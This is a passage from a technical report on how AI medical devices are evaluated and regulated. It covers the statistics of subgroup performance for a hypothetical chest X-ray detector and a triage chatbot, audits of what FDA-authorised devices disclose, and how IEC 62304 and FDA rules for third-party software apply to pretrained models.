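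A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true values that are reasonably compatible with a result. The device found 6 of 8 collapsed lungs in young patients, which gives an exact interval for its sensitivity of about 35% to 97%. If the true sensitivity were 35%, the device would find 6 or more out of 8 about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 97%, it would find 6 or fewer about as rarely. So the device may miss anywhere from about 3% to 65% of collapsed lungs in this group. A device with a true sensitivity of 90% would find 6 or fewer out of 8 about 19% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence of a problem.

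Overall sensitivity doesn't show how well the device works in young patients. It is 90% across all 100 patients with a collapsed lung, and would still have been 84% if the device had missed all eight of the young patients.

A small sample can still show a large failure. The device found 12 of the 20 collapsed lungs on portable X-rays, which gives an interval from 36% to 81%. Although this interval is very wide, all of it is below the 85% minimum, so the manufacturer can conclude that the device falls short on portable machines. Showing that the device meets the minimum takes more patients. Even if it had found all 8 collapsed lungs in the young patients, the lower end of the interval would have been 63%. To raise the lower end to 85%, the device would have to find 23 out of 23.

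In its draft, the FDA suggests comparing the end of the confidence interval with a performance goal set in advance, and it generally doesn't accept a main analysis that relies on the point estimate alone. By that standard, the X-ray product hasn't even shown its overall claim of 85%. Finding 90 out of 100 gives an interval from 82% to 95%, and the lower end is below the claim.

The number of diseased patients needed to estimate a sensitivity *p* to within a margin *d* is approximately

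n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, the manufacturer needs 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 139, patients with a collapsed lung. If 10% of the subgroup has a collapsed lung, that requires about 1,390 patients from the subgroup. Specificity is much easier to estimate, because it uses the 90% of those patients who don't have a collapsed lung.

To detect a difference between two groups, the manufacturer also has to choose the power of the test, meaning the chance that it will detect a difference of a given size if there is one. For a power of 80%, the number in each group is approximately

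n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a drop from 90% to 80%, that comes to about 197 patients with a collapsed lung in each group. The table covers some related questions, using similar approximations and 80% power wherever the manufacturer is trying to prove something. Exact methods require slightly more patients.

| What the manufacturer wants to do | Patients with a collapsed lung | All patients, at 10% prevalence |
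|---|---|---|
| Estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 points | 139 | 1,390 |
| Detect a drop from 90% to 80% | 197 per group | 1,970 per group |
| Show at least 85%, if the truth is 90% | 363 | 3,630 |
| Show that one group is less than 10 points worse, if both are at 90% | 142 per group | 1,420 per group |
| Show that one group is less than 5 points worse, if both are at 90% | 566 per group | 5,660 per group |

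These are numbers of patients, so several X-rays of the same patient count once. People in intensive care often have an X-ray every day, so 200 portable images might come from 30 people. A model that misses a collapsed lung on Monday will probably miss it again on Tuesday. The FDA's draft warns that treating these images as independent makes confidence intervals too narrow.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal

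The device found 6 of 8 collapsed lungs (75%) in patients under 25 and 84 of 92 (91%) in everyone else. Fisher's exact test, a standard significance test, gives a p-value of about 0.18, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. A manufacturer could truthfully write that it found no statistically significant difference between the two age groups, and many readers would take this to mean that the device works equally well in both.

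The non-significant result does not show that the device performs equally well in young patients. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 51 points worse in young patients to 3 points better. The result was non-significant because the test included only eight young patients with a collapsed lung, and with four it would have been even less likely to detect a difference. Accepting non-significant results as evidence of equal performance would therefore give manufacturers a reason to test fewer patients.

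To show that performance is similar, the manufacturer must assume that it differs until the data show otherwise. Before the test, the manufacturer and clinicians decide the largest tolerable difference, called the equivalence margin. If the margin is 5 points, the whole confidence interval for the difference must lie between −5 and +5. Usually only worse performance matters for safety, so the manufacturer only has to show that performance in the subgroup is less than 5 points worse, which statisticians call non-inferiority. Under this approach, a test that is too small fails because its interval is too wide.

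The manufacturer needs to justify the margin on clinical grounds. A margin of 10 points requires a quarter as many patients as one of 5, but it lets the manufacturer call sensitivities of 81% and 90% equivalent, even though the device would miss nine more of every hundred collapsed lungs in one group than in the other. For the X-ray product, showing that sensitivity reaches 85% in each group seems more useful than showing that the two groups are alike, because a device can be equally poor in both. Showing this also takes fewer patients than showing equivalence within a 5-point margin.

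### Getting more from scarce patients

Patients under 25 make up 8% of the X-ray test set. If the manufacturer collected consecutive patients until it had 5,660 under 25, it would need more than 70,000 patients in total. Instead, it can enrich the test set by including more patients from the subgroup, or more with the disease, than consecutive collection would yield. For example, it could search several hospitals' archives for young patients whose radiology report mentions a collapsed lung.

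Enrichment distorts any figure that depends on the mix of patients. Suppose half the collapsed lungs in an enriched test come from patients under 25, and sensitivity is 75% in them and 91.3% in the rest. Overall sensitivity in the test is then 83%. In the intended population, only 8% of collapsed lungs occur in young patients, so the correct overall figure is 0.08 × 75% + 0.92 × 91.3%, or 90%. Predictive value needs a similar correction for prevalence. Archive searches also find obvious cases most easily. If a radiologist overlooked a small collapsed lung, the report won't mention it and the search won't find it, so the test will make the device look better than it is.

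Another approach is partial pooling, in which the statistician assumes that the groups are broadly similar and draws each group's estimate towards the average, most strongly for the smallest groups. The estimates then vary less by chance and are often more accurate overall. But suppose the statistical model gives the overall figure of 90% the same weight as 24 extra patients. The estimate for the young patients becomes (6 + 21.6) / (8 + 24), or 86%, and the device appears to meet its 85% minimum in a group where its raw result was 75%. The higher figure comes from assuming that the groups are similar, which the test was supposed to check. A manufacturer can reasonably report the pooled figure beside the raw one, with the number of patients, but shouldn't rely on the pooled figure alone to show that the device meets its minimum in a small group. Merging several small groups into one called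 "other" is a cruder form of pooling and can hide a failure in any of them.

The FDA's draft accepts synthetic data, such as X-rays produced by a generative model, in a submission if the manufacturer fully explains how it made them and why they suit the purpose. Synthetic data can be useful for controlled experiments, such as darkening or rotating real images to see when the device starts to fail, but they can't replace missing patients. If a generative model learned what a collapsed lung looks like in young people from eight examples, a thousand images from it would be variations on those eight, plus whatever assumptions are built into the model. If a device detected 750 of the thousand, the confidence interval would be roughly 72% to 78%, but it would apply only to the detection rate on that model's images. The true rate for young patients could still be anywhere from 35% to 97%.

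### Many groups at once

Bias can be worst in groups defined by two traits together, such as sex and ethnicity, and tests include fewer patients from these groups. Two sexes, four age bands, five racial groups and two types of X-ray machine make 80 combinations. The X-ray test has 100 patients with a collapsed lung, an average of about one per combination. No analysis can make up for so few patients, so the manufacturer has to choose a few clinically important combinations in advance, such as elderly patients on portable machines, and recruit for them.

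Testing many groups also produces false alarms, as in the radiology experiment with 216 comparisons between races. Even with 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The usual correction (Bonferroni's) divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 tests, detecting a drop from 90% to 80% then requires 374 diseased patients per group instead of 197. The FDA's draft asks manufacturers to say in advance how they will handle multiple testing, but leaves the method to them.

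Whether to correct for multiple comparisons depends on which mistake would be worse. A company that wants to advertise better results in one of 20 groups should correct, because the finding may be luck. Correction also makes real failures harder to detect, so a company looking for groups that its device might harm should be more reluctant to use it. It would do better to treat every suspicious result as a reason to collect data from more patients in that group.

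If the device has to reach its minimum in every group, the tests need no correction for multiple testing to limit false passes, because failing in any one group defeats the claim. However, with five groups and a power of 80% in each, a device that truly performs well in every group has only about a 33% chance of passing all five tests.

### Missing data

Image archives often lack patients' race and sometimes other demographic data. When these data are unavailable, the FDA, in its draft, asks the manufacturer to explain why, justify the evaluation without them, and say how it has controlled the resulting risk.

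The common solution is to leave out patients with missing data. This is safe only if those patients are like the others, and they may not be, since staff may skip the form for someone who arrives unconscious. A manufacturer can calculate how much the missing data could change the result. Suppose race is missing for 20 of the 100 patients with a collapsed lung, and the device missed 4 of those 20. Among the 20 patients recorded as Black, it found 18, or 90%. If the 4 missed patients of unknown race were all Black and the other 16 were not, the true figure would be 18 out of 24, or 75%. If the 16 were Black and the 4 were not, it would be 34 out of 36, or 94%. If the device would be acceptable at both extremes, the missing data matter little. Here it isn't acceptable at 75%, so the manufacturer needs better records.

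Some manufacturers might guess a patient's race from a name, an address or even the image. Errors in these guesses tend to make real differences between groups look smaller, so finding little or no difference is weaker evidence of equal performance than it seems. Recorded data can also mislead. According to the draft, a hospital and a manufacturer may both have a field called "sex" when one means sex at birth and the other means what the patient reported.

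The device itself can also exclude patients from a test, because many products check image quality first and reject poor images. If the X-ray product rejected 5 of the 8 portable images on which it missed a collapsed lung, its measured sensitivity on portable X-rays would rise from 60% (12 of 20) to 80% (12 of 15), although it would find no more collapsed lungs. The FDA's draft recommends reporting how many cases the quality check rejects, then recalculating the results counting every rejected case as an error. Manufacturers should do this for each subgroup, because blurred images are more common in patients who can't hold still.

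### Labels and model cards

Under the draft, the manufacturer should put subgroup results in the device's labelling for each threshold that a hospital can choose. The labelling should also describe the patients in the training and test data, and any known limitations, including ones too minor for a formal warning, such as a training set with only a few patients who had a rare form of the disease.

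A manufacturer can report subgroup performance on a model card, a short standard summary of what a model does, how well it performs and where its data are limited. The FDA encourages model cards but doesn't require them. Its draft guidance includes a completed card for a fictional product that screens electrocardiograms for "Disease X", tested on 25,000 patients in five US health systems. Overall sensitivity is 84%, with a confidence interval from 82.9% to 85%. Separate tables give results by race, age, recording device and hospital.

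The example is a good template but also shows how subgroup tables can mislead. In one row, sensitivity is 83.6% for Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander patients, who make up 0.3% of the sample, or 75 people. If a fifth of them have the disease, as in the whole sample, that figure is based on about 15 patients. Detecting the disease in 13 of 15 would give a confidence interval of roughly 60% to 98%. The FDA left placeholders for the intervals because the data are invented, and it tells manufacturers to fill them in. The model card includes a warning that performance in people under 40 may not be fully characterised because they were only 10% of participants. That group has 2,500 people in the test alone, yet the card has no such warning for the group of 75. The fictional study also excluded everyone whose age or race was missing, with no discussion of who they might be. The tables give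 predictive value but no specificity, so a reader can't tell whether a lower predictive value in one group comes from more false alarms or from less disease.

The draft also says that telling users about a significant risk, including poor performance in a subgroup, may not be enough to control it. If the X-ray product's manual says that the device misses 40% of collapsed lungs on portable X-rays, a radiologist with a long list of images still cannot tell which unflagged one to open first.

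### What authorised devices have disclosed

Audits of public documents have found that few manufacturers disclosed much about subgroups. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) covers the approval documents of 692 AI-enabled devices authorised from 1995 to 2023. Only 3.6% reported race or ethnicity, 81.6% didn't report the age of the study subjects, and 99.1% gave no socioeconomic data. These figures concern who took part in the tests, which readers need to know to interpret any results by group.

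Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined the summaries of 691 devices cleared up to 2023 and found no demographic information in 95.5% of them. Yet Muralidharan and colleagues found ages for about 18% of devices, in a sample that must overlap almost completely with this one. The two teams evidently counted different things as reporting, so neither percentage should be quoted as exact.

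*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) covers 903 devices listed by August 2024 and addresses subgroup performance more directly. The summaries of 505 devices reported a clinical performance study. Of those, 28.7% gave sex-specific data and 23.2% addressed age groups, or about 16% and 13% of all 903 devices. All three audits cover devices from before the FDA's January 2025 draft, so they can't show whether the draft has changed what manufacturers publish.

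The audits also can't show what the FDA saw. The auditors read public summaries, which leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information, while the agency's reviewers had the full submissions. A 510(k) applicant may also replace the summary with a statement that it will supply the safety and effectiveness information on request. So the audits don't show that 96% of manufacturers failed to test their devices in different racial groups. Surely some ran the tests without publishing the results, and some never ran them. Only the FDA could determine how many did, by counting the subgroup analyses in its files.

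Windecker and colleagues report that 24.1% of the 903 summaries included an explicit statement that the manufacturer had done no clinical performance study. Those manufacturers can't have had subgroup results from such a study. However, some of their products may only sharpen images or take measurements, and bench tests can be enough for those.

Unpublished evidence is almost as unhelpful to hospitals as missing evidence. A hospital that treats mostly elderly patients can't use an analysis in a confidential file. The FDA's draft would only partly fix this. Its list of items for the public summary includes the demographic make-up of the training and test data, but results by subgroup appear only in the draft's advice on labelling and in the worked example. A manufacturer could therefore follow the list exactly without publishing any results by subgroup.

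### When the output is text

Everything so far assumes a device that gives a yes-or-no answer. A chatbot might instead ask patients about chest pain and advise them whether to go to an emergency department. Patients describe the same pain in different words, and a language model's advice may depend on the wording as well as the symptoms.

FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, sets out ten elements of a possible benchmark for such devices. Element R.2 is subgroup performance and covers demographics, dialects, accents and literacy levels, according to a table in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review. R.2 belongs to a part of the benchmark called generalizability, which concerns whether a device's abilities persist across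 the conditions it is likely to meet, according to the law firm WSGR. The discussion paper has received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, so R.2 may change or disappear.

Testers can change the dialect or literacy level of a written case while keeping the medical facts the same, whereas they can't show the X-ray product the same chest from a patient of a different age or race. Suppose the manufacturer has 300 descriptions of chest pain that all need emergency care, each written both in standard English and in the words of someone who reads and writes with difficulty. The chatbot sends 270 of the first set to hospital and 255 of the second. It gets 20 cases right only in the standard version and 5 right only in the other. Because each case is compared with itself, the 5-point gap has a confidence interval of about 2 to 8 points and is statistically significant. With two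 unrelated sets of 300 cases and the same totals, the interval would run from just below zero to 10 points, and the manufacturer could have reported no significant difference.

The method's weakness is the rewriting, because a writer who changes only the spelling and vocabulary won't reproduce every way in which patients' messages differ. Someone who struggles with written English may also leave out the symptom that matters or answer a different question from the one the chatbot asked. The discussion paper considers synthetic data and simulated patients for this kind of testing, and according to WSGR it includes a question about how manufacturers should allow for differences from real data. At a minimum, the manufacturer should check its rewritten cases against real conversations with patients from each group. It has to test accents with recorded speech, since the error may occur when the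 software turns sound into text, before the language model processes it.

Scoring is harder too. A chatbot can give equally correct advice to everyone in sentences that some patients can't follow, so the test has to measure what patients understood and would do next. Innolitics reports that the paper expects those who grade open-ended answers to be independent of both the device manufacturer and the model's developer, even when the grader is a language model. An independent grader can still share the chatbot's bias. If it also handles a dialect badly, it may approve poor answers given to people who speak that dialect, and the benchmark will show no gap. The manufacturer can check for this by having clinicians grade a sample of the answers given to each subgroup and comparing their marks with the grading model's, subgroup by subgroup, because a check on the pooled answers alone could miss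 the problem.

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so testers run each case several times. Ten runs of 30 cases show how consistent the chatbot is on those cases, but they provide far less information about a group of patients than 300 different cases would. The paper acknowledges that clinical studies of these devices may not have enough patients to test traditional measures of effectiveness, and asks how manufacturers should choose sample sizes. It also states that the test applies to the finished device, including its prompts, safeguards and screen. Even if the developer of the underlying language model publishes good results for a dialect, the manufacturer still has to test its own chatbot on that dialect.

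## Off-the-shelf software rules applied to foundation models

Tests on patients show how well a finished device works, but the manufacturer also has duties for each component it did not develop. In the X-ray product, the most important such component is the image encoder. The rules on these components are older than foundation models. The FDA first issued its guidance in 1999, and IEC 62304, which calls the components SOUP, followed in 2006.

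### Two definitions

AAMI's *Medical device software* (2016), the American edition of IEC 62304, defines SOUP as a software item that is either already developed and generally available but wasn't developed "for the purpose of being incorporated into the medical device", or was developed earlier and lacks adequate records of its development. A note adds that a complete medical device software system can't be SOUP. A company that downloads a finished detector for collapsed lungs and sells it under its own name therefore can't treat the whole product as SOUP.

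The definition covers weights only if they are software. AAMI's standard defines a software item as any identifiable part of a computer program, such as source code or "control data". It doesn't define control data, but an encoder's weights seem to qualify because they are numbers that determine what a program does with an image.

The FDA's *Off-The-Shelf Software Use in Medical Devices* (2023) defines off-the-shelf software as a generally available component for which the manufacturer "cannot claim complete software life cycle control", and gives operating systems and printer libraries as examples. The FDA's 2005 software guidance also used the term SOUP, but the 2023 version dropped it, according to Innolitics' *off the shelf software best practices faqs and examples*.

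Both definitions cover almost anything a company can buy or download. They differ on software that isn't generally available, which can be SOUP if its records are missing but can't be off-the-shelf software. Neither definition mentions trained models, so the answers in this table are interpretations of the wording.

| Model | SOUP? | Off-the-shelf software? |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights, used unchanged | Yes | Yes |
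| Downloaded weights, fine-tuned by the manufacturer | The original weights are, the tuned ones arguably not | The original weights are, the tuned ones arguably not |
| Model reached over a provider's interface | Probably | Probably |
| Model trained in-house without records | Yes, if it predates the device project | No |

The X-ray product's encoder is the simplest case because anyone can download it, its developer didn't make it for this device, and the manufacturer uses the weights unchanged. The small classifier on top is the manufacturer's own software and needs the full development process.

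Fine-tuning is the hardest case. If the manufacturer continued to train the encoder on its own X-rays, most of the weights would change slightly. Nobody else would have the resulting file, and the manufacturer would have made it for this device, so the first reason for calling it SOUP would no longer apply. The second would apply only if the missing pretraining records count as records of the new file's development.

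If the tuned encoder isn't SOUP, it is the manufacturer's own software. For the most dangerous products, IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), the amendment that brought the standard to its current form, requires the manufacturer to document a design detailed enough for each software unit to be implemented correctly. The manufacturer can describe its fine-tuning in that much detail, but not the pretraining. An engineer who modifies a code library can list the changed lines and treat the rest as SOUP, but weights can't be separated this way. The most defensible solution is to register the original weights as SOUP and treat the fine-tuning as the manufacturer's own development, with full records of the data, settings and results.

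The chest pain chatbot might send patients' messages to a language model running on the model provider's computers. *Extending SOUP to ML Models When Designing Certified Medical Systems* (Stirbu, Granlund and colleagues, 2021) argues that a third-party model is SOUP whether the manufacturer includes it as a library, loads it as data while the program runs, or calls it as a service. The definition fits a service less well than a library, because the manufacturer never holds a copy of the model, and it is debatable whether the model is part of the device. But excluding it would exempt the component the manufacturer controls least. The FDA also asks for a complete description of any links to software outside the device, so the manufacturer would have to describe the connection in either case.

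The in-house case might arise if a company's research team trained an encoder three years ago and has since lost its notes. The encoder is SOUP because its records are missing, even though the manufacturer made it. This shouldn't excuse poor record-keeping, since the definition covers items "previously developed" and so presumably excludes a model that the team trains today for this device without taking notes. IEC 62304's separate procedure for legacy software applies only to medical device software already legally on the market, so an old research model doesn't qualify.

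### Safety classes

The duties for SOUP depend on how much harm the software could do. Under IEC's amendment, software is in class A if it can't contribute to a hazardous situation, or if the risk is acceptable once the manufacturer accounts for safeguards outside the software. If the risk is unacceptable, the software is in class B when the possible harm is a non-serious injury and class C when it is death or serious injury.

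The X-ray product belongs in class C. Its manufacturer might argue for class A because the outside safeguards can include healthcare procedures, and a radiologist eventually reads every image. But the harm comes from delay, which a later reading doesn't undo.

The FDA instead has two levels of documentation, Basic and Enhanced. A device needs Enhanced documentation if a software failure could create a hazardous situation with a probable risk of death or serious injury. The manufacturer assesses this risk before applying any risk controls, so it can't move the device to the Basic level by adding safeguards, as it can move to a lower class under IEC 62304. The X-ray product would need Enhanced documentation.

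### Identifying and installing the encoder

Clause 8.1.2 of IEC 62304 requires the device manufacturer to record each SOUP item's title, manufacturer and unique designator, such as a version number. This applies to all three classes, according to OpenRegulatory, which offers compliance courses to device makers. The clause works well for a file of weights. The manufacturer can also record the file's digital fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters a single weight. The FDA suggests that a device should ideally check at start-up that all its software is the correct version and, if not, warn the operator and shut down safely. The X-ray product could make this check by comparing fingerprints.

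A fingerprint of the weights doesn't cover everything that affects the encoder's output. Before an X-ray reaches the encoder, other code shrinks the image and rescales its brightness, and a different version of that code can change the output even if the weights stay the same. The manufacturer should therefore also register any of this code that came from someone else, along with the libraries that run the model. A model accessed through an API may have no fixed version. The manufacturer can record the provider's name for it, but the provider may later use that name for a different model.

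Clause 5.3.4 requires the manufacturer to specify the hardware and software that a SOUP item needs. This is the easiest clause to apply to an encoder because, much like other programs, an encoder needs a certain processor, a certain amount of memory, and particular versions of certain libraries. However, processors can round numbers differently, so a patient might score 0.5001 on one machine and 0.4999 on another. If the threshold is 0.5, only the first machine flags the patient. The manufacturer should fix the numerical precision and repeat its tests on each type of hardware it supports.

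Clause 5.1.5 requires a plan for integrating software items, including SOUP, and for testing them together. Stirbu and colleagues recommend using the model developer's validation data, if available, to check that the manufacturer has integrated the model correctly. For example, if the developer publishes 50 X-rays with the encoder's output for each, the manufacturer can run the same images and compare the outputs. That would reveal mistakes such as feeding the encoder negatives, in which bone appears dark and air appears light.

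The comparison shows only that the manufacturer's copy behaves like the developer's. An engineer testing a drug dose calculator can work out the right answer by hand, but the only way to find out what the 200th number in an encoder's output should be for a given X-ray is to run the encoder. If the original encoder fails to pick up small collapsed lungs, a perfect copy will fail too, and will still pass the comparison. The product could satisfy every clause of IEC 62304 and still miss most collapsed lungs, because the standard doesn't cover validation of the finished device.

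### Specifying what the encoder must do

For software in classes B and C, clause 5.3.3 requires the manufacturer to specify the functional and performance requirements that a SOUP item must meet for its intended use. A library that decompresses image files is easy to specify. Each valid file has one correct picture, so a requirement to reproduce it exactly within half a second is complete.

The manufacturer can specify some of the encoder's properties in the same way, such as the image size it accepts, how many numbers it returns, how quickly it returns them, and that the same image always gives the same result. But the device mainly needs the encoder to preserve the signs of a collapsed lung, including a small one on a portable X-ray. To check this, the manufacturer has to train a classifier on the numbers and measure its performance, rather than inspect the numbers directly, so the requirement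 has to be statistical. For example, a simple classifier trained on the encoder's output might have to reach 85% sensitivity on each type of X-ray machine, at a stated specificity.

This satisfies the clause, which asks only for requirements necessary for the intended use. The manufacturer doesn't have to specify everything the encoder can do, which would be impossible for a model that others use to analyse tumours or count cells. But a statistical requirement doesn't specify the correct output for any particular image. If the encoder produces strange numbers for one patient, the manufacturer can't tell from the specification whether it has found a defect or one of the misses the requirement allows.

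The problem is worse for the chatbot because patients can type anything, whereas the X-ray encoder receives one kind of input and the device makes one decision with the output. A requirement to send 95% of emergencies to hospital does not specify what the chatbot should do when a patient asks it to recommend a dose of aspirin for a child.

### Known and unknown defects

Clause 5.1.7 requires the manufacturer to plan how it will manage risks from software, including SOUP. For the encoder, the manufacturer can list possible problems, such as lost detail, learned shortcuts, bias inherited from the pretraining data, or tampering, and then has to find controls for them.

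A common way to control the risk from an unreliable component is to isolate it. Clause 5.3.5 of IEC 62304, which applies to class C software, requires the manufacturer to identify any separation between software items that is necessary to control risk, and gives running them on different processors as an example. The FDA also asks whether safety functions are isolated from new off-the-shelf components. In an infusion pump, a separate program can limit the flow even if the component that draws the screen crashes. The encoder can't be isolated from the decision about a patient, because everything the classifier receives about the image comes through the encoder. The manufacturer could add a second, independent model as a check, but would then have to validate it too.

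Clause 7.1.3, which applies to classes B and C according to OpenRegulatory's *62304 mapping*, requires the manufacturer to evaluate published lists of anomalies in its SOUP. This is routine for ordinary software. For example, if the maker of a database reports that version 4.2 loses records when the disk is full, the device manufacturer decides whether this could harm a patient and, if so, adds a safeguard or waits for version 4.3.

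Model developers rarely publish a comparable list of anomalies. AAMI's text defines an anomaly as a condition that deviates from what specifications or similar documents lead people to expect, or from "someone's perceptions or experiences". If the developer never specified that the encoder would preserve the signs of a collapsed lung, losing them doesn't deviate from any specification. The developer may list limitations on a model card, but a general warning that the model may do worse in under-represented groups doesn't describe an event that the manufacturer can enter in its risk file. If there is no published list, the manufacturer can comply by recording its absence.

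The FDA's advice is more useful here. When a manufacturer adds or changes an off-the-shelf component, the agency recommends reading the supplier's error reports and searching the literature and the internet for other users' experience. A company that built its product on Rad-DINO could find Gupta and colleagues' study of that encoder this way. It can use the study in place of an anomaly list and keep its own log of failures found in testing.

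Clause 5.1.12, which IEC added in 2015 for classes B and C, may also help. It requires the manufacturer to have a procedure for identifying the categories of defect that its programming technology may introduce, and for documenting evidence that they don't contribute to unacceptable risk. The committee was presumably thinking of programming languages, some of which make it easy to overwrite the wrong part of memory. If training also counts as a programming technology, which is a generous reading, the categories would include shortcuts, inherited bias and backdoors. The manufacturer would then have to look for these problems and document evidence on each, even when the developer has reported none.

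### When the encoder changes

Clauses 7.4.1 and 7.4.2 require the manufacturer to determine whether a change, including a change to SOUP, could create new causes of harm or interfere with existing risk controls. For a code library, the manufacturer can often use the release notes to narrow this analysis. If a new version only corrects date handling, the manufacturer can concentrate on the parts of its product that use dates.

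A new version of the encoder may differ from the old one in every weight. Its 200th output may be unrelated to the old encoder's 200th output, so the existing classifier won't work. The manufacturer then has to train a new classifier and set new thresholds. If it had lowered the threshold for portable X-rays as a risk control, the old value would be meaningless for the new classifier.

AAMI defines regression testing as the testing needed to determine that a change has not made the system worse or introduced new defects. The FDA recommends a regression test of the full system after a change to off-the-shelf software, because the manufacturer doesn't know the component's internal logic. With a model, it can be hard to decide whether the new version has passed. Suppose the old and new versions of the X-ray product each find 90 of the 100 collapsed lungs in the test, but the new version finds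 6 that the old one missed and misses 6 that the old one found. Sensitivity is unchanged, yet the change would have harmed six patients. The manufacturer should therefore compare the versions patient by patient and check whether the six newly missed images have something in common, such as all coming from portable machines.

A manufacturer with its own copy of the weights can avoid all this by keeping the old version for as long as it likes, but one that uses the model through a provider's interface depends on the provider's decisions about updates.

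### What the FDA asks about the developer

For devices that need Enhanced documentation, the FDA recommends evidence about how the developer made the off-the-shelf software, in addition to test results. The manufacturer should provide assurance that the developer's methods were appropriate and sufficient for this use, for example by reviewing the developer's design and qualification documents. The manufacturer should also show how it would maintain the device if the developer changed the software or stopped supporting it.

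A commercial supplier might allow such a review or send its confidential details directly to the FDA in a master file. The organisation that posted the X-ray encoder on a public website may do neither. According to the FDA, the software "may not be appropriate" for the device if the assurance is impossible and the remaining risk is also unacceptable under the manufacturer's own risk plan. A manufacturer that knows almost nothing about an encoder's origins can therefore still use it if it can show by other means, mostly tests of the whole device, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

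### Whether models need more than SOUP procedures

Stirbu and colleagues propose extending the SOUP procedures to third-party models. The manufacturer would list the model as an item in its software design, include it in its integration and risk management plans, and examine it for security threats. It would also have to ensure that the developer's documentation explains the input data, algorithm design and output in enough detail to control the risks.

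The last condition goes beyond the SOUP clauses, which exist largely because suppliers of general components had no reason to document them for medical use. In their short paper, Stirbu and colleagues don't explain what a manufacturer should do if the developer refuses, and they don't try the procedure on a real model. They argue that ordinary software records are not enough and that developers of medical software should also keep versions of their training data and experiments, which medical regulations had not yet covered.

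St John Lynch, McHugh and colleagues, in *Evaluating Pre-trained 3rd Party AI Models in Medical Device Software Development*, agree that pretrained models are software of unknown provenance (SOUP), but call them "a special kind of SOUP" that needs additional guidance. They note that current standards require no more control over such a model than over other SOUP, such as a development tool. But a model can pick up bias and false medical claims from its training data, and nobody can inspect all of that data for poisoning. They recommend that the manufacturer plan its tests for the worst case if the supplier won't provide information about the data.

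St John Lynch and colleagues' examples of transfer problems are weaker than their general argument. In one, a Swedish language model already adapted to clinical notes needed further fine-tuning and more labelled data to find adverse drug events in patient records with an F1 score of about 0.8 (F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, and 1 is perfect). This shows that a medical model may not suit a new medical task, but the researchers found the problem through ordinary testing. St John Lynch and colleagues also warn that errors could arise if a related product in English reuses technology from TELL 2.0, a speech-based test of cognitive decline developed in Spanish, but they don't report any such errors.

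St John Lynch and colleagues also polled 44 people at a conference on medical device cybersecurity in Boston in October 2025. 30% said they used pretrained models in developing their products, 61% said they didn't, and 9% weren't sure. When asked what such a model is, 43% chose "an AI component", 34% a SOUP item under IEC 62304, and 14% an integrated software item. They conclude that the industry is unclear about how to identify these models and therefore how to control them.

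The poll is poor evidence for that conclusion. Its answer options overlap, because the encoder in the X-ray product is an AI component, a SOUP item and part of the integrated software. Someone who chose "AI component" may have known that IEC 62304 applies. The sample is also small. If 15 of 44 people chose SOUP, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 20% to 50%. That interval assumes the audience was typical of the industry, which people at a cybersecurity conference may not be. The researchers can't tell whether the people who classed the models as SOUP were the ones who used them, and they describe the poll as only an early indicator.

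The researchers propose a checklist and would like the IEC, the international body for electrical standards, to publish it as a technical report. Manufacturers could then use it as guidance without having to comply with it. Two of the researchers sit on European and international standards committees for healthcare, so they know the gaps well but may also be inclined to see another document as the solution.

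According to St John Lynch and colleagues, the Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, has asked the FDA to clarify that its quality system requirements don't apply to companies that develop foundation models. Device manufacturers would then be responsible for meeting those requirements, but may have no way to obtain the information they need to do so.

### What the standards cover

China has a standard specifically for pretrained models in medical devices, YY/T 1833.5-2024, which is voluntary. St John Lynch and colleagues compared their checklist with it and adopted some of its guidance. The resulting comments cover models from any source, including open-source ones that nobody designed for medicine. They describe what the model's documentation should contain:

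- the version, architecture and training settings
- the type, amount and quality of the training data, and how the developer labelled and divided them
- the task on which the developer trained the model, and its performance on that task
- the hardware and software needed to run or fine-tune it

The comments also call for the provider to declare, in most cases with written evidence, how well the model is likely to perform after fine-tuning for a medical task, whether its results are consistent, and how well it handles noisy or unfamiliar data. They only encourage a declaration about its resistance to deliberate attack.

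Most of this would be useful to the X-ray manufacturer. The amount and type of pretraining data could show whether the encoder had seen many portable X-rays. The declaration about performance after fine-tuning is less realistic, because the developer of a general encoder can't test it on every disease that someone might use it for. The approach also depends on the provider's cooperation, and a developer who gives weights away and sells nothing in China has little reason to follow a voluntary Chinese standard.

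St John Lynch and colleagues found no equivalent in Europe or the United States, and no sign that the European or international committees had started one. ISO/TS 24971-2 covers many of the relevant hazards, but it excludes language models and generative AI, and critics say the boundary of that exclusion is unclear. The specification presumably covers the X-ray product's encoder, which learned from images alone. CheXzero, which learned partly from radiologists' reports, contains a model of language but doesn't generate text. If a manufacturer keeps only the half of such a model that processes images, whether the exclusion applies could depend on how the developer trained the encoder, even though the device never handles text.

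A second edition of IEC 62304 will take longer than many manufacturers expected. Trade pages listed it for August 2026, but in July the Johner Institute, a German consultancy for device makers, reported that the working group had received nearly 1,500 comments on its 2025 draft and was preparing another. The institute expects a final draft no earlier than 2028 and publication perhaps in 2029, though the IEC forecasts publication in October 2028. The committee's previous attempt at a second edition failed, and that draft was marked as withdrawn around the start of 2022.

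The new edition may not solve the problem in any case. Its proposed scope, in BSI's *BS EN IEC 62304 BS EN 62304 Ed2. Medical device software*, explicitly includes health software with AI and software that runs in the cloud. The proposal keeps the SOUP requirements and treats training data as having their own life cycle. But it excludes data quality and the validation of "emergent characteristics" of AI software, and refers manufacturers to other standards and technical sources for these, which won't include ISO/TS 24971-2 for a device built on a language model.

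### Is testing the whole device enough?

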